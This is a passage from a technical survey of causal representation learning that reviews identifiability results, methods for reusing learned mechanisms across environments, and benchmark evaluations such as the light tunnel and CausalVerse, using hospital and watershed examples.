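environments. Here n is the number of latent variables and s the number without effects. The number m counts pairs of variables that are directly linked or share an effect, and t counts triangles among those pairs. The shortened watershed has five variables, six such pairs (its five arrows, plus snowpack and soil water, which both affect runoff), two triangles and one variable without effects. It would need 34 environments, even if we ignore the confounding from evapotranspiration.

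With enough environments, the theorem guarantees that the graph can be recovered exactly. Each latent variable may still be mixed with its "surrounding parents", meaning any of its causes that also directly influence all of its effects. Of the five variables in the watershed, only streamflow can be mixed in this way. It has no effects, so its cause, runoff, counts as a surrounding parent. The recovered variable could be streamflow plus any function of runoff, because this sum is also a function of runoff plus noise. A perfect intervention on streamflow would reveal the mixing by cutting the arrow from runoff, but a soft intervention may not.

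The next table compares results that allow soft interventions, mostly as Ng and colleagues summarise them.

| Result | Latent mechanisms | Mixing function | Variables changed per environment | Graph | Each variable may be mixed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One | Upstream order only | Everything upstream |
| Varıcı and co-authors | Nonlinear | Linear | One | Exact | Surrounding parents |
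| Varıcı and co-authors, later | Any | Linear | Several | Upstream order only | Everything upstream |
| Jin and Syrgkanis | Any | Any | One, with known pairs | Exact | Surrounding parents |
| Zhang and co-authors | Any | Any | Several | Links without directions | Certain neighbours |
| Ng and colleagues | Nonlinear, normal noise | Any | Several | Exact | Surrounding parents |

In a 2026 revision of their paper, Ng and colleagues withdrew their claim that their result was stronger than Jin and Syrgkanis's. Both results leave the same ambiguity, but Ng and colleagues' method requires less knowledge of the interventions and more assumptions about the noise. They correctly recovered two simulated graphs, each with three latent variables, and left tests on real data for future work.

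Finding 34 watersheds with long records would not be hard, since the American river dataset has 531. But the mechanisms also have to differ enough from one watershed to another. If wet soil shed water exactly the same way in every valley, that mechanism would never change, and the theorem would not apply. The stability that makes a mechanism worth reusing therefore makes it harder to identify with this theorem. For patients, each person would need a record long enough to reveal the full distribution of their measurements. A heart monitor could supply that, but a few dozen clinic visits could not.

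### Few environments and finite samples

The minimum of one intervention per latent variable applies only if each environment changes a single variable. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) uses environments that change several at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of latent variables.

They assume that the mechanisms and f are linear and that the measurements contain no noise of their own, so x = Bz for some matrix B. An intervention silences a variable, fixing it at zero throughout an environment. For any two variables, one environment must silence one of them and not the other, and another environment must do the reverse. Four environments can do this for six variables:

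| Environment | Silenced | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | z₁, z₂, z₃ | z₄, z₅, z₆ |
| 2 | z₁, z₄, z₅ | z₂, z₃, z₆ |
| 3 | z₂, z₄, z₆ | z₁, z₃, z₅ |
| 4 | z₃, z₅, z₆ | z₁, z₂, z₄ |

Each latent variable moves the measurements in one direction, given by its column of B. In environment 3, the measurements can vary only in the directions of z₁, z₃ and z₅, and in environment 4 only in those of z₁, z₂ and z₄. The two environments share only the direction of z₁. Repeating this comparison for each variable recovers all of B. The analyst does not need to know in advance which variables are silent, and can work this out from the number of directions that different environments share. With ten environments, the same design could handle 252 variables.

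To find the graph, Lee and colleagues use two further datasets in which no variable is silent and each noise term's variance changes by a different ratio from one dataset to the other. Comparing the covariance matrices then recovers the noise terms, just as it recovered ε instead of z₁ in the example from Squires and colleagues. Because the method has already found the latent variables, it can use them to express each noise term, which equals its variable minus the effects of that variable's causes. In that example, ε = z₁ + z₂, so z₂ influences z₁ with a coefficient of −1.

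Lee and colleagues also prove how accurate the estimates are with limited data, which few earlier papers had done. With high probability, the typical error in a column of B is at most a constant times

√(r log(pn) / n)

where n is the total number of samples, p the number of measurements in each sample, and r the largest number of active variables in any of the environments with interventions. Halving the error takes roughly four times as much data. The only earlier bound that Lee and colleagues know of, for interventions on single variables, shrinks with the fourth root of n, so halving the error would take sixteen times as much. Adding sensors costs little. With 100,000 samples, going from 100 measurements to 10,000 raises the required sample size by less than a third.

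The graph needs more data. The method recovers it exactly, with high probability, if the weakest arrow is stronger than a constant times

√(d² log(pn) / n)

where d is the number of latent variables. An arrow half as strong takes about four times as much data to detect, and so does an arrow of the same strength in a system with twice as many latent variables. Because the constants are unspecified, the formulas do not give the number of patients a study would need. For a rough idea of scale, Squires and colleagues used between 1 million and 100 million simulated samples to test their own method on a model with ten latent variables and effect sizes taken from cancer cells.

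The intended applications include gene-editing experiments that disable several genes at once. Silencing a variable is less plausible in patients, because no hospital's patients all have exactly the same blood pressure or severity of illness. Some watersheds come closer, since a valley that never freezes has no snowpack. But the snow is missing because the weather is different, so this is not an intervention on snowpack alone. The method also looks for directions in which the data do not vary, and measurement noise from gauges and satellites hides these by adding variation in every direction.

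If its assumptions held, the method would help considerably in tailoring causal models to individuals, because it identifies which variables have had their usual mechanism replaced in each environment. However, it can only detect mechanisms that have stopped working altogether, and patients more often differ in how strongly or quickly a mechanism works.

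## Reusing learned mechanisms in unseen settings

Suppose a method has recovered the latent variables behind one hospital's records and the mechanisms that connect them. This saves work at a second hospital only if some of what the method learned also holds there. The usual reason to expect this is the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, under which a new environment changes only a few mechanisms.

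Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, give a formal version. If Iᵉ is the set of variables whose mechanisms are different in environment e, the joint distribution there is

pᵉ(x₁, …, x_d) = ∏ⱼ in Iᵉ pᵉ(xⱼ | paⱼ) × ∏ⱼ not in Iᵉ p(xⱼ | paⱼ)

The hypothesis is that Iᵉ contains at least one of the d variables but not all of them. This is a weak requirement, since a system in which nine of ten mechanisms change would meet it. The practical benefit depends on how many mechanisms stay the same.

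For the two hospitals with opposite prescribing habits, the causal model has seven numbers: the share of severe cases, two prescribing rates and four recovery rates. Only the prescribing rates differ at the second hospital, so an analyst can reuse the other five numbers and estimate the new rates as soon as doctors there have treated some patients, without waiting to see who recovers. One could also factorise the same distribution backwards, as p(y) p(t | y) p(x | t, y). This also takes seven numbers and fits the first hospital equally well, but all seven change at the second. For example, the share of severe cases among treated patients who recovered falls from 73% to 14%.

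### Early experiments

Parascandolo, Kilbertus and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms*, tried to learn mechanisms as separate, reusable parts. They altered images of handwritten digits in ten ways: shifting them four pixels in one of eight directions, inverting light and dark, or adding noise. Ten small neural networks, called experts, received the altered images with no label identifying the alteration. Another network scored each expert's output by how much it resembled an unaltered digit, and the program trained only the expert with the highest score. An expert that happened to be slightly better at removing noise would therefore score highest on noisy images, be trained on them, and improve further.

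In seven of ten runs, each expert learned to undo one alteration. In the other three, one expert handled two alterations and another handled none. A standard classifier recognised 40% of the altered digits, but after the experts had processed them, its accuracy came close to the 99% it reached on unaltered digits. The experts also undid alterations to letters from other alphabets, which they had not seen in training. They could undo three alterations in a row when the researchers chose which experts to apply.

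The result depended on first training the experts to copy their input. Without this step, only one run in ten went reasonably well. Using trained experts on a new source of images also requires knowing that the source alters images in familiar ways. The experts might help with a scanner that adds a known kind of noise, but not with a hospital that prescribes differently.

Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, tested causal direction using the idea that a model with the correct direction should have less to re-estimate after a change. Suppose A causes B, each has N possible values, and only p(A) changes. A model with the correct direction has to re-estimate N − 1 numbers, while a model with the reverse direction has to re-estimate N² − 1. For N = 10, the counts are 9 and 99.

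They trained both models on plenty of data, changed p(A), and let the models adapt to new examples one at a time. Over 10,000 runs, the correct model typically adapted faster. Its advantage was largest in the first 10 to 20 examples and eventually disappeared, because either model can fit the new distribution given enough data. In another experiment, the program changed p(A) repeatedly and gave more weight to whichever direction had predicted the new examples better. It settled on the correct direction within 500 changes. They could also use the same signal to undo a simple mixing function that rotated A and B by 45 degrees, which is a very small case of causal representation learning.

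The method needs a few examples from the new setting and no label for what changed. But these experiments changed only the cause, and Bengio and colleagues note that the advantage would be smaller if p(B | A) changed instead. In *Efficiently Disentangle Causal Representations*, Li, Hestness and colleagues (2022) skip the adaptation and compare how much each model's error rises on the new data. Their method found the right direction in all 100 runs after 3 iterations, compared with 33 for the original. It also assumes that p(B | A) stays fixed.

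### When the causal model adapts faster

Counting parameters turns out to be a poor explanation of adaptation speed. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, point out that guarantees for stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model slightly after each example, usually don't depend on the number of parameters. What matters is how far the parameters have to move. After T steps, the expected error is at most

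(D/c + cB²) / (2√T)

where D is the squared distance from the starting parameters to the best ones, c sets the step size, and B limits how strongly one example can pull on the parameters.

If the cause changes, Bengio and colleagues' intuition holds. For variables with K possible values, D is at least K times larger for the reversed model than for the causal one.

The reversed model can adapt faster when the change is to the effect. Le Priol and colleagues consider an intervention that gives Y a new distribution regardless of X. The causal model stores a separate distribution of Y for each of the K values of X, and all K have to change to the new one. The reversed model stores the distribution of Y once, so it only has to update that distribution and remove the old dependence between X and Y. When the new distribution is far from the old ones, the reversed model's parameters start closer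 to their new values than the causal model's do.

Their simulations with K = 20 confirmed this. When they drew the original distributions the way Bengio and colleagues did, the reversed model adapted faster after a change to the effect. When they drew them differently, neither model was consistently faster. For normally distributed variables, the causal model adapted slightly faster after a change to the cause, and the two adapted equally fast after a change to the effect.

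Fast adaptation therefore reliably indicates the right direction only if the analyst already knows that the cause changed. With Bengio and colleagues' distributions, an equal mix of the two kinds of change still favours the causal model on average. A program that could infer which intervention had happened might also avoid the problem by dropping the arrow and learning one distribution for Y. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) reports that causal models adapted only slightly faster than other modular models, although their updates were concentrated in the modules that the intervention had affected.

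### Finding the graph from what changes

Sparse shifts can also reveal causal direction without adaptation. The table uses the earlier example of two clinics that use the same diagnostic test.

| | First clinic | Second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 50% | 10% |
| Tests positive, if diseased | 90% | 90% |
| Tests positive, if healthy | 10% | 10% |
| Tests positive | 50% | 18% |
| Has the disease, if positive | 90% | 50% |

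One of the two mechanisms changes when we factorise the model from disease to test result, but both change when we factorise it from test result to disease. Perry and colleagues prove that, for two linked variables, a change in either causal mechanism alters both factors of the reversed model, apart from exact coincidences. If only one causal mechanism has changed, the direction with fewer changes is therefore correct. If the second clinic had also bought a different test, both directions would show two changes, and we could not tell the correct direction from the count.

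For larger graphs, they propose the Mechanism Shift Score. For each pair of environments, it counts the variables whose distribution, given their supposed causes, differs between the two. The true graph never scores higher than any other. Comparing pairs matters because two hospitals may differ in only one or two mechanisms. Across twenty hospitals, every mechanism probably differs somewhere, so a test on the pooled data would show that all of them change.

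The method starts from the graphs that fit the conditional independences in the data. If there are G of them, and each mechanism has the same probability ρ of differing between two environments, then n environments single out the true graph with a probability of at least

1 − G(1 − ρ(1 − ρ))^⌊n/2⌋

where ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down. Three variables that are all linked to one another have six possible graphs. The guarantee reaches 95% with 34 environments if ρ is ½, and with 102 if ρ is 0.1. Fewer may be enough, since this is only a lower bound. Mechanisms that almost never change are as unhelpful here as mechanisms that almost always do.

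Perry and colleagues also applied the score to measurements of eleven proteins under nine experimental conditions. They started with the graphs that imply the same independences as a published network, and the score singled out one whose arrows mostly match the published ones. The mismatches involve proteins that may influence each other in loops, or arrows for which earlier methods gave conflicting results.

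To use the score, an analyst must measure all the relevant variables in every environment, and any hidden confounder must stay constant within each one. The analyst doesn't need to know which mechanisms changed, but must assume that few did. Perry and colleagues call sparse shifts "a hypothesis regarding causal systems, not a fact". They suggest that whether shifts are sparse depends on the level of description. The laws of physics don't shift at all, while in a model with a few coarse variables every mechanism may shift, because each one depends on many unmeasured causes. Hospital records, which reflect billing codes and local testing habits, seem closer to the coarse end.

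### Carrying learned variables into a new environment

Talon, Lippe and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Reusability and Compositionality of Causal Representations*, go beyond variables that somebody has already measured. Their method, DECAF (Detect Changes and Adapt Factors), reuses causal variables that another method has learned from sequences of images. At every time step there may be an intervention, and a label records which causal variables it targets, though not the values it gives them. DECAF has four steps:

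1. Learn the causal variables in a source environment with an existing method. The tests used 250,000 samples for this.
2. Train a classifier to infer the targets of each intervention from the learned variables before and after it.
3. Run the classifier in the new environment. If its rate of false alarms differs by more than a set threshold, mark the variables concerned as changed.
4. Keep the unmarked variables. Pass the marked ones through an invertible neural network, and train it so that each new variable responds to only one intervention label.

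One test uses the video game Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Interventions change the ball's horizontal or vertical position in the source environment, but in the new one they change its distance from the centre of the screen or its angle. The variables for the paddles and scores carry over, but the two for the ball have to be relearned from 5,000 samples. The table shows how well the learned ball variables match the true ones (R², ideally 1) and, after the slash, how much they overlap with other variables (ideally 0).

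| Method for learning the variables | Source model unchanged | Whole model retrained on new data | DECAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| CITRIS | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.77 / 0.34 | 0.93 / 0.09 |
| LEAP | 0.85 / 0.24 | 0.64 / 0.16 | 0.84 / 0.18 |
| DMSVAE | 0.50 / 0.25 | 0.53 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.14 |
| iVAE | 0.59 / 0.53 | 0.58 / 0.51 | 0.71 / 0.20 |

DECAF helps most with CITRIS, a method designed for data with intervention labels. With LEAP, it separates the variables better than the unchanged source model but doesn't match them any better. For every method except CITRIS, Talon and colleagues had to use the true values of the causal variables to work out which variable each learned coordinate corresponded to.

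With 750 new samples, DECAF outperformed both alternatives for three of the four methods on images of coloured tiles generated from six variables. Across 40 transfers between versions of this dataset, it detected every changed variable and only once marked an unchanged one as changed. On rendered images of a 3D object, with 1,000 new samples, retraining the whole model worked well for CITRIS, but DECAF did better for the other methods. DECAF's advantage shrinks as data accumulate. In Pong, retraining the whole DMSVAE model worked as well as DECAF once there were enough new samples.

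DECAF can also combine variables from several sources. Suppose the paddles move separately in a new version of Pong. One source describes the ball as the new version does but always moves the paddles together, while another moves the paddles separately but describes the ball differently. DECAF takes the ball variables from the first source and the paddle variables from the second. Combining sources this way beat the alternatives for every method except LEAP, whose source model had failed to learn the ball's position. With the coloured tiles, combining two sources gave nearly perfect variables from 750 samples.

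These results are good for so little new data, but the changes were mostly changes of coordinates. Talon and colleagues assume that the same underlying process runs in both environments, which differ only in how some variables are expressed. This assumption would hold if one hospital recorded total doses and another recorded doses per kilogram of body weight, provided both also recorded weight, but not if their patients responded differently to the drug. The tests also measure only whether the variables carry over to the new environment, not whether predictions do. Talon and colleagues leave using the variables to learn the new environment's dynamics for future work.

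Outside simulations, the main obstacle is obtaining the intervention labels. Talon and colleagues give the example of gene knockouts, where researchers have the labels because they choose which gene to disable. A medical chart shows which drug a patient took, but not which latent variables the drug acted on. A storm affects most of a watershed at once. A modeller would also need hundreds or thousands of labelled observations from the new setting, far more than a few dozen clinic visits provide.

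### Predicting the effect of a dose that nobody has taken

Data on low doses usually cannot settle what a much higher dose would do. Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, describe conditions under which the data do determine the answer, even if the curve isn't a straight line. Their model is

Z := MA + V

X := g(Z)

Y := ℓ(Z) + U

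where A is an action such as a dose, Z is a list of latent variables, X is the raw measurements and Y is the outcome. The noise terms V and U can depend on each other, which allows for hidden confounding between Z and Y, but A must be independent of both. The function ℓ can be curved, while the effect of A on Z has to be linear. The average outcome at a new dose a* is then

E[Y | do(A = a*)] = E[ℓ(Ma* + V)]

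Suppose Z is the level of a drug in the blood, measured relative to some typical level so that it can be negative. Let Z := A + V, where A is the dose and V is normally distributed with variance 1, and let Y := ℓ(Z) + U with ℓ(Z) = Z². Nobody has taken a dose above 1. The average outcome at dose a is a² + 1, which only ranges from 1 to 2 in the data, and we could not learn from a regression of Y on dose that it rises to 10 at a dose of 3. But blood levels vary much more than doses do. At a dose of 1, about 2% of patients already have a level above 3, and we can use their outcomes to learn the shape of ℓ in that region. We can then use the linear relation to calculate how many patients would reach each level at a dose of 3.

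The method works because an unseen dose mostly produces blood levels that some patients in the data already have. This also limits how far it can extrapolate beyond the observed doses. At a dose of 6, half the patients would have levels above 6, but at a dose of 1, only about one patient in 3.5 million does. The theory requires that V can take any value, but a real sample will contain few extreme values.

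Confounding needs an extra step. Patients who retain more of the drug may also be frailer, so a simple regression of Y on Z would mix up the two influences. Saengkyongam and colleagues first estimate V as the part of Z that the dose does not explain, and then fit

E[Y | Z = z, V = v] = ℓ(z) + λ(v)

where λ captures the confounding. The dose moves Z among patients with the same V, which makes it possible to separate ℓ from λ. Economists call this the control function approach.

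All this assumes that Z has been measured. If only raw measurements X are available, an encoder has to recover Z, but it doesn't have to separate the latent variables from one another. One of the paper's theorems shows that any invertible linear mixture of them, plus a constant, is enough. For example, if the encoder returns 2Z + 5, the estimated effect of the dose doubles and the estimated ℓ adjusts to match, so the predicted outcome is the same. Most causal representation learning has a stricter requirement. The method also doesn't need to learn which latent variables cause which.

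Another theorem shows how to find such an encoder. It has to be invertible, and the average of its output has to be a linear function of A. Under the following conditions, these two properties hold exactly when the encoder recovers Z up to a linear mixture and a constant:

- A varies over a continuous range, and there are at least as many separate actions as latent variables.
- V has a sufficiently smooth distribution (a normal distribution qualifies).
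- The mixing function g is smooth, gives different measurements for different states, and adds no noise of its own.

The researchers trained an autoencoder with a penalty for departures from linearity and tested it only on simulated data. With two, four and ten latent variables, they trained it on actions between −1 and 1 and predicted the outcomes of actions between −3 and −1. Its errors were much smaller than those of a neural network that predicted Y directly from A, and similar to those of a version given the true Z. In a one-dimensional test, its predictions improved as the range of training actions widened.

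Using the trained model requires only the value of the new action, because everything else is assumed to stay the same. The method therefore extends a model to new doses in the same population, but does not by itself extend it to another hospital. If patients there metabolise the drug differently, V has a different distribution and would have to be measured again. The method can still work for a drug whose effect levels off at high doses, if the levelling off happens between Z and Y and not between A and Z.

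### New combinations of known conditions

Doses have an order, so we can ask what happens above the highest one tested, but many new conditions, such as disabling a gene that nobody has disabled before, have no such order. Von Kügelgen and co-authors (2025) studied when a model is guaranteed to predict the effects of these unseen perturbations. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives that guarantee as a special case of a more general theory of identifiability and extrapolation.

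A concept modulation model has four stages:

attribute → modulator → concept → measurements

An attribute is a known condition, such as an environment or a treatment. Each attribute selects a modulator, a set of numbers that determines the distribution of the latent variables (the "concepts"). The latent variables then produce the measurements. The same rule turns modulators into distributions for every attribute, so data about one condition provide some information about others.

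The theory compares each condition a with a reference condition a₀, using what Yi and colleagues call the attribute potential:

log p(c | a) − log p(c | a₀)

Anything the two conditions share cancels out, as in the identifiability proofs that compare environments. Suppose two models fit all the observed conditions equally well. Under the theory's assumptions, some transformation turns one model's latent variables into the other's and preserves the potential for every observed condition. The two models then make the same prediction for an unseen condition if and only if the transformation also preserves the potential for that condition.

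A case with two drugs shows how this could work. Let c be a single latent variable with variance 1 and mean 0 in untreated patients, and assume that it is normally distributed under every treatment. One drug raises the mean by 1 and the other raises it by 2. Their potentials are

c − ½ and 2c − 2

Nobody has taken both drugs. If their effects are additive, the mean for both together is 3 and the potential is 3c − 4½. This equals the sum of the two separate potentials, apart from a constant that is set by the requirement that probabilities sum to one. Any transformation that preserves the separate potentials therefore also preserves the combined one, so all models that fit the single-drug data and assume additive effects give the same prediction for the combination. If the drugs interact, the combined potential has an extra term that the single-drug data cannot determine.

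An analyst must therefore know how the new condition relates to the old ones. Descriptions such as "both drugs" or a dose provide this information, but the name of a new hospital doesn't, because it doesn't indicate which modulator the hospital has. For a river without a gauge, descriptors such as slope and soil type could serve as attributes, but only if their relation to the modulators is simple enough to learn from the observed rivers.

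### Choosing the causal structure from data

Methods that look for invariant representations require choosing in advance what should stay the same, and the right choice depends on the causal structure. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) propose SaCRL, a method that makes this choice from the data, considering three possible structures.

| Structure | Medical example | What should not depend on the environment |
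|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal: the target causes the features | Symptoms of a disease | The representation, among cases with the same target |
| Confounded descendant: features cause the target, and a hidden variable influences the features | Biomarkers that share a genetic cause with the diagnosis | The target, among cases with the same representation |
| Confounded outcome: some features cause the target and others result from it, with a hidden variable behind the target and its effects | Vital signs that respond to the disease and to unrecorded severity | The representation, over all cases |

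For each structure, SaCRL measures how far the learned representation is from meeting the condition in the last column. It then adds a penalty to the prediction error:

prediction error in the worst environments + λ × softmin(V₁, V₂, V₃)

V₁ to V₃ are the three violations, and the soft minimum gives most weight to the smallest. The reasoning is that a representation can satisfy the correct condition and still predict well, but must discard useful information to satisfy a wrong one.

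On simulated data with 5,000 samples, SaCRL identified the correct structure in at least 95% of runs. It did so in 75% to 95% of runs on five tasks based on published networks, none of which had the anti-causal structure. These tests show that the method can distinguish the three structures when one of them is true.

The evidence for better prediction is weaker. On a version of ColoredMNIST in which the colour clue reverses in the new environment, SaCRL scored 45.2% there, compared with 27.2% for ordinary training and 21.3% for invariant risk minimisation. All three scored below the 50% or so expected from guessing at random between the two possible answers. SaCRL chose the correct, anti-causal structure in 92% of runs, but that can't fully explain its lead, because CIRCE, an existing method that always assumes this structure, scored only 10.3%, about the same as relying on colour alone.

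Behnam and Wang also tested it on three image collections from DomainBed, using a pretrained network with fixed weights. The table shows average accuracy on the domain left out of training.

| Collection | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation | SaCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) | 62.2% | 62.2% | 64.3% |
| VLCS (four photograph collections) | 74.3% | 74.5% | 78.7% |
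| OfficeHome (everyday objects in four styles) | 56.5% | 56.1% | 59.6% |

They chose the weight λ by its accuracy on the test domain, which a hospital can't do before it has outcomes from the new setting. When they trained the whole network instead of keeping it fixed, SaCRL scored 95.0% on photographs, the new domain, and ordinary training scored 95.1%. All the methods were already close to their limit on photographs, so this comparison provides little evidence about harder domains.

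The structures SaCRL selected on PACS are also hard to interpret causally. It chose the confounded descendant structure when photographs or cartoons were left out, and the anti-causal structure when paintings or sketches were left out. How a picture of a dog relates to the label "dog" shouldn't depend on which style the researchers leave out. A statistical test also rejected all three conditions in every case, so Behnam and Wang describe the selected structure as only the closest of the three.

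SaCRL does not require the analyst to specify the causal structure, but it does require labelled data from several environments, and its choices were unstable with only two. In principle it needs no data from the new setting. However, the analyst must assume that the structure that best fits the old environments also holds in the new one, and must set λ without the test outcomes that Behnam and Wang used.

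## Tests of causal representation learning on systems with known causes

Researchers can check whether a method has recovered the right latent variables only if they already know what those variables are. They usually lack this knowledge in the settings where the methods would be most useful. For example, no hospital has a record of patients' true severity of illness to compare with a learned estimate. Most researchers therefore test their methods on simulated data, which usually satisfy the method's assumptions. These tests can expose a mistake in a proof or a program, but they provide little evidence of how well the method would work on real scans or satellite images. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) see an "inherent conflict of interest" when the only evidence for a new method is data that its developers generated.

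If a learned representation improves predictions on real photographs, however, nobody can check whether it has captured causes or only useful correlations. The tests below are meant to avoid this problem by using either a system whose causes the researchers control or a result they can check by other means.

### Scores for recovered variables and graphs

The usual score is the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC. With d true variables zᵢ and learned variables ẑⱼ,

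MCC = (1/d) Σᵢ |corr(zᵢ, ẑ_π(i))|

where π pairs each true variable with a different learned one, in whichever way makes the total largest. A score of 1 means that each true variable has a learned counterpart that matches it up to scale and sign.

An MCC well above zero can still mean failure. The meaningless blends of soil depth and rainfall described earlier, (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, have an MCC of 0.71 because each blend has a correlation of 0.71 with the variable it is matched to.

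Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, describe three further problems. First, the score can rise when the true variables are correlated, as causally related variables usually are, even if the method separates them no better. A method that returns 2z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂ has an MCC of 0.89 if z₁ and z₂ are independent and 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9, although it mixes them equally in both cases. Second, common versions of the score count only matched pairs, so a method that recovers one variable out of ten and drops the rest can score 1. Third, small samples inflate the score. With half as many learned variables as samples, pure noise scored 0.83. Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting the score of a random representation alongside the method's score.

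Papers also calculate the MCC differently. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) fits a small neural network to each pair of variables instead of using a linear correlation, so curved relations also raise the score. When nobody knows the true variables, researchers sometimes calculate the MCC between two training runs, as *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) describes. This shows whether a method learns the same variables in both runs, but those variables could still be wrong.

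A second score is the R² from predicting the true variables with all the learned ones together. It shows whether the learned variables contain the information, but not whether the method has separated the true variables from each other. For graphs, the structural Hamming distance (SHD) counts the arrows that must be added, removed or reversed to turn the learned graph into the true one, so a perfect match scores 0.

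### The light tunnel

For *The Causal Chambers*, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) built a computer-controlled wind tunnel and light tunnel to test causal methods. In the light tunnel, red, green and blue lights shine through two rotating polarising filters towards a camera, and sensors along the way measure the light. A computer sets the brightness of each colour and the angle of each filter. These five inputs serve as the latent causal variables, and the images and sensor readings serve as the measurements.

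The physics is simple. The camera receives light in proportion to

cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the filter angles and β is a small constant, because the filters never block all the light. Turning both filters by the same amount leaves the brightness unchanged, but reflections at the edge of the image reveal their individual positions. An ordinary neural network trained on labelled images can recover all five inputs, so the images do contain the information.

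Gamella and colleagues tested one method from each of three families. They also ran each method on noise-free images and sensor readings simulated from the same inputs.

| Method | Score | Simulated data | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | MCC (ideally 1) | 0.891 | 0.285 |
| Contrastive | SHD (ideally 0) | 2.0 | 7.6 |
| CITRIS | R² with the matching input (ideally 1) | 0.120 | 0.092 |
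| CITRIS | Highest R² with any other input (ideally 0) | 0.636 | 0.620 |

The contrastive method learns from the differences between environments. It received 10,000 images from an environment without interventions and 10,000 from each of five others, in which an intervention shifted the average of one input. The researchers made the inputs influence each other linearly with normally distributed noise, as the method requires. The method did fairly well on the simulated images, although correlations between the inputs may have inflated its MCC. It failed on the real images, where five random starts gave very different graphs. Its SHD of 7.6 means most of the graph was wrong, since five variables form only ten pairs.

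Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure to noise in the mixing function. The lights flicker 2,000 times a second, the sensors add errors, and the strength of both effects at the camera depends on the filter angles. The method's theory covers noise that is added to the measurements, but this noise is more complicated, and the software is written for noiseless data. Noise also makes it harder for the method to detect interventions from the data, as it must. The explanation is plausible, though the real images may differ from the simulated ones in other ways. Adding realistic noise to the simulated images would test it more directly.

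The second method uses several views of the same system and should recover whatever inputs they share. The test used four views. The first was the image, which depends on all five inputs. The second combined the current drawn by the lights with readings from the first two light sensors, and depends only on the three colours. The other two were sensors that each measured one filter angle. The method recovered the colours from the first two views, even though the sensor view broke one of its assumptions. But it could not recover either angle from the image and the matching angle sensor, although that sensor's reading is almost identical to the angle. The part of the network that processed images had not learned the angles. The same network could learn them from labels. The method did no better on simulated images, so noise does not explain the failure.

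CITRIS, the method whose learned variables DECAF adapted most successfully in Pong, uses time series labelled with the input each intervention targeted. When Gamella and colleagues tested it, it failed on both real and simulated data. Its developers had used the true causal variables to choose among trained models, but Gamella and colleagues left out this step because a user would not have those variables.

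The researchers searched over training settings, repeated simulated tests from the original papers and got help from the developers of two of the methods, but they cannot rule out that a different network or more data would have made the multiview method or CITRIS succeed. They also chose the causal relations between the inputs themselves, so the benchmark tests assumptions about the mixing function but not about how real causes influence one another. They think a method that fails in such a simple system will probably fail in more complex ones, but that success in the tunnel would not guarantee success elsewhere. Every method was trained and scored on the same tunnel, so the benchmark measures only how well a method recovers the inputs, not transfer to other systems.

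### CausalVerse

*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses realistic computer graphics instead of a physical device. The benchmark has 24 scenes of people in rooms, physical processes, robots and traffic, each with 3 to more than 100 causal variables. The researchers wrote the simulations, so they know every variable and every causal link between them.

They first ran the methods on three kinds of image without making the data satisfy the methods' assumptions. The images show a ball on a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring, and light bending as it passes between materials. The table gives averages over the three.

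| Method | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network trained on the true variables | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient change (uses differences between domains) | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism sparsity (assumes few causal arrows) | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Every causal method averaged below 0.6 on MCC, but three of the four had a high R². The representations from those three contained most of the information about the causal variables but did not separate one variable from another. The contrastive and multiview methods are guaranteed in theory only to recover variables in blocks, so this result is not quite a failure for them. But with a mixed block, a hospital could not reuse the mechanism for severity and replace the one for prescribing.

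The sufficient change method is meant to separate individual variables, but it needs at least 2n + 1 domains, where n is the number of variables that change between domains. The images came from only four domains. When Chen and colleagues generated a new version of the spring scene with enough domains, the method's MCC clearly improved. Incorrect domain labels were worse than too few domains. In a test on images of people in rooms, they lowered R² to −6.8, far worse than predicting the average every time. The equivalent mistake in medicine would be recording patients under the wrong hospital.

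Video was even harder. None of five time-series methods had an MCC above 0.26 on recordings of falling objects and of a robot at work.

These failures have a different source from the contrastive method's failure in the light tunnel. CausalVerse has no sensor noise, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation, so noise cannot explain the low scores. Like the light tunnel experiments, the comparison tests whether a method can recover the variables, but not whether the result is useful in a scene missing from training.

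### Recovering a robot's joints as a block

If separating individual variables is too ambitious, a method could try to recover a group of them as a block. Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, prove that this requires much weaker interventions, which may be soft and may each affect several variables at once. The two main conditions are that the block of affected variables contains all the causes of its members, and that the interventions together change it in as many independent directions as it has variables. The theorem still assumes independent samples and a known number of latent variables.

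Acartürk and colleagues tested their method on images of a simulated robot arm, where the latent variables are the angles of six joints. The first test satisfied all the standard assumptions for recovering the joints individually, including two interventions on each joint. They compared their method with RoboPEPP, a network that learns joint angles from labelled images. The errors below are root mean squares over the six joints, converted from the squared errors in the paper.

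| Method | Labelled poses used in training | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Causal representation learning | None | 19° |
| RoboPEPP | 1% of the data (about 1,300) | 22° |
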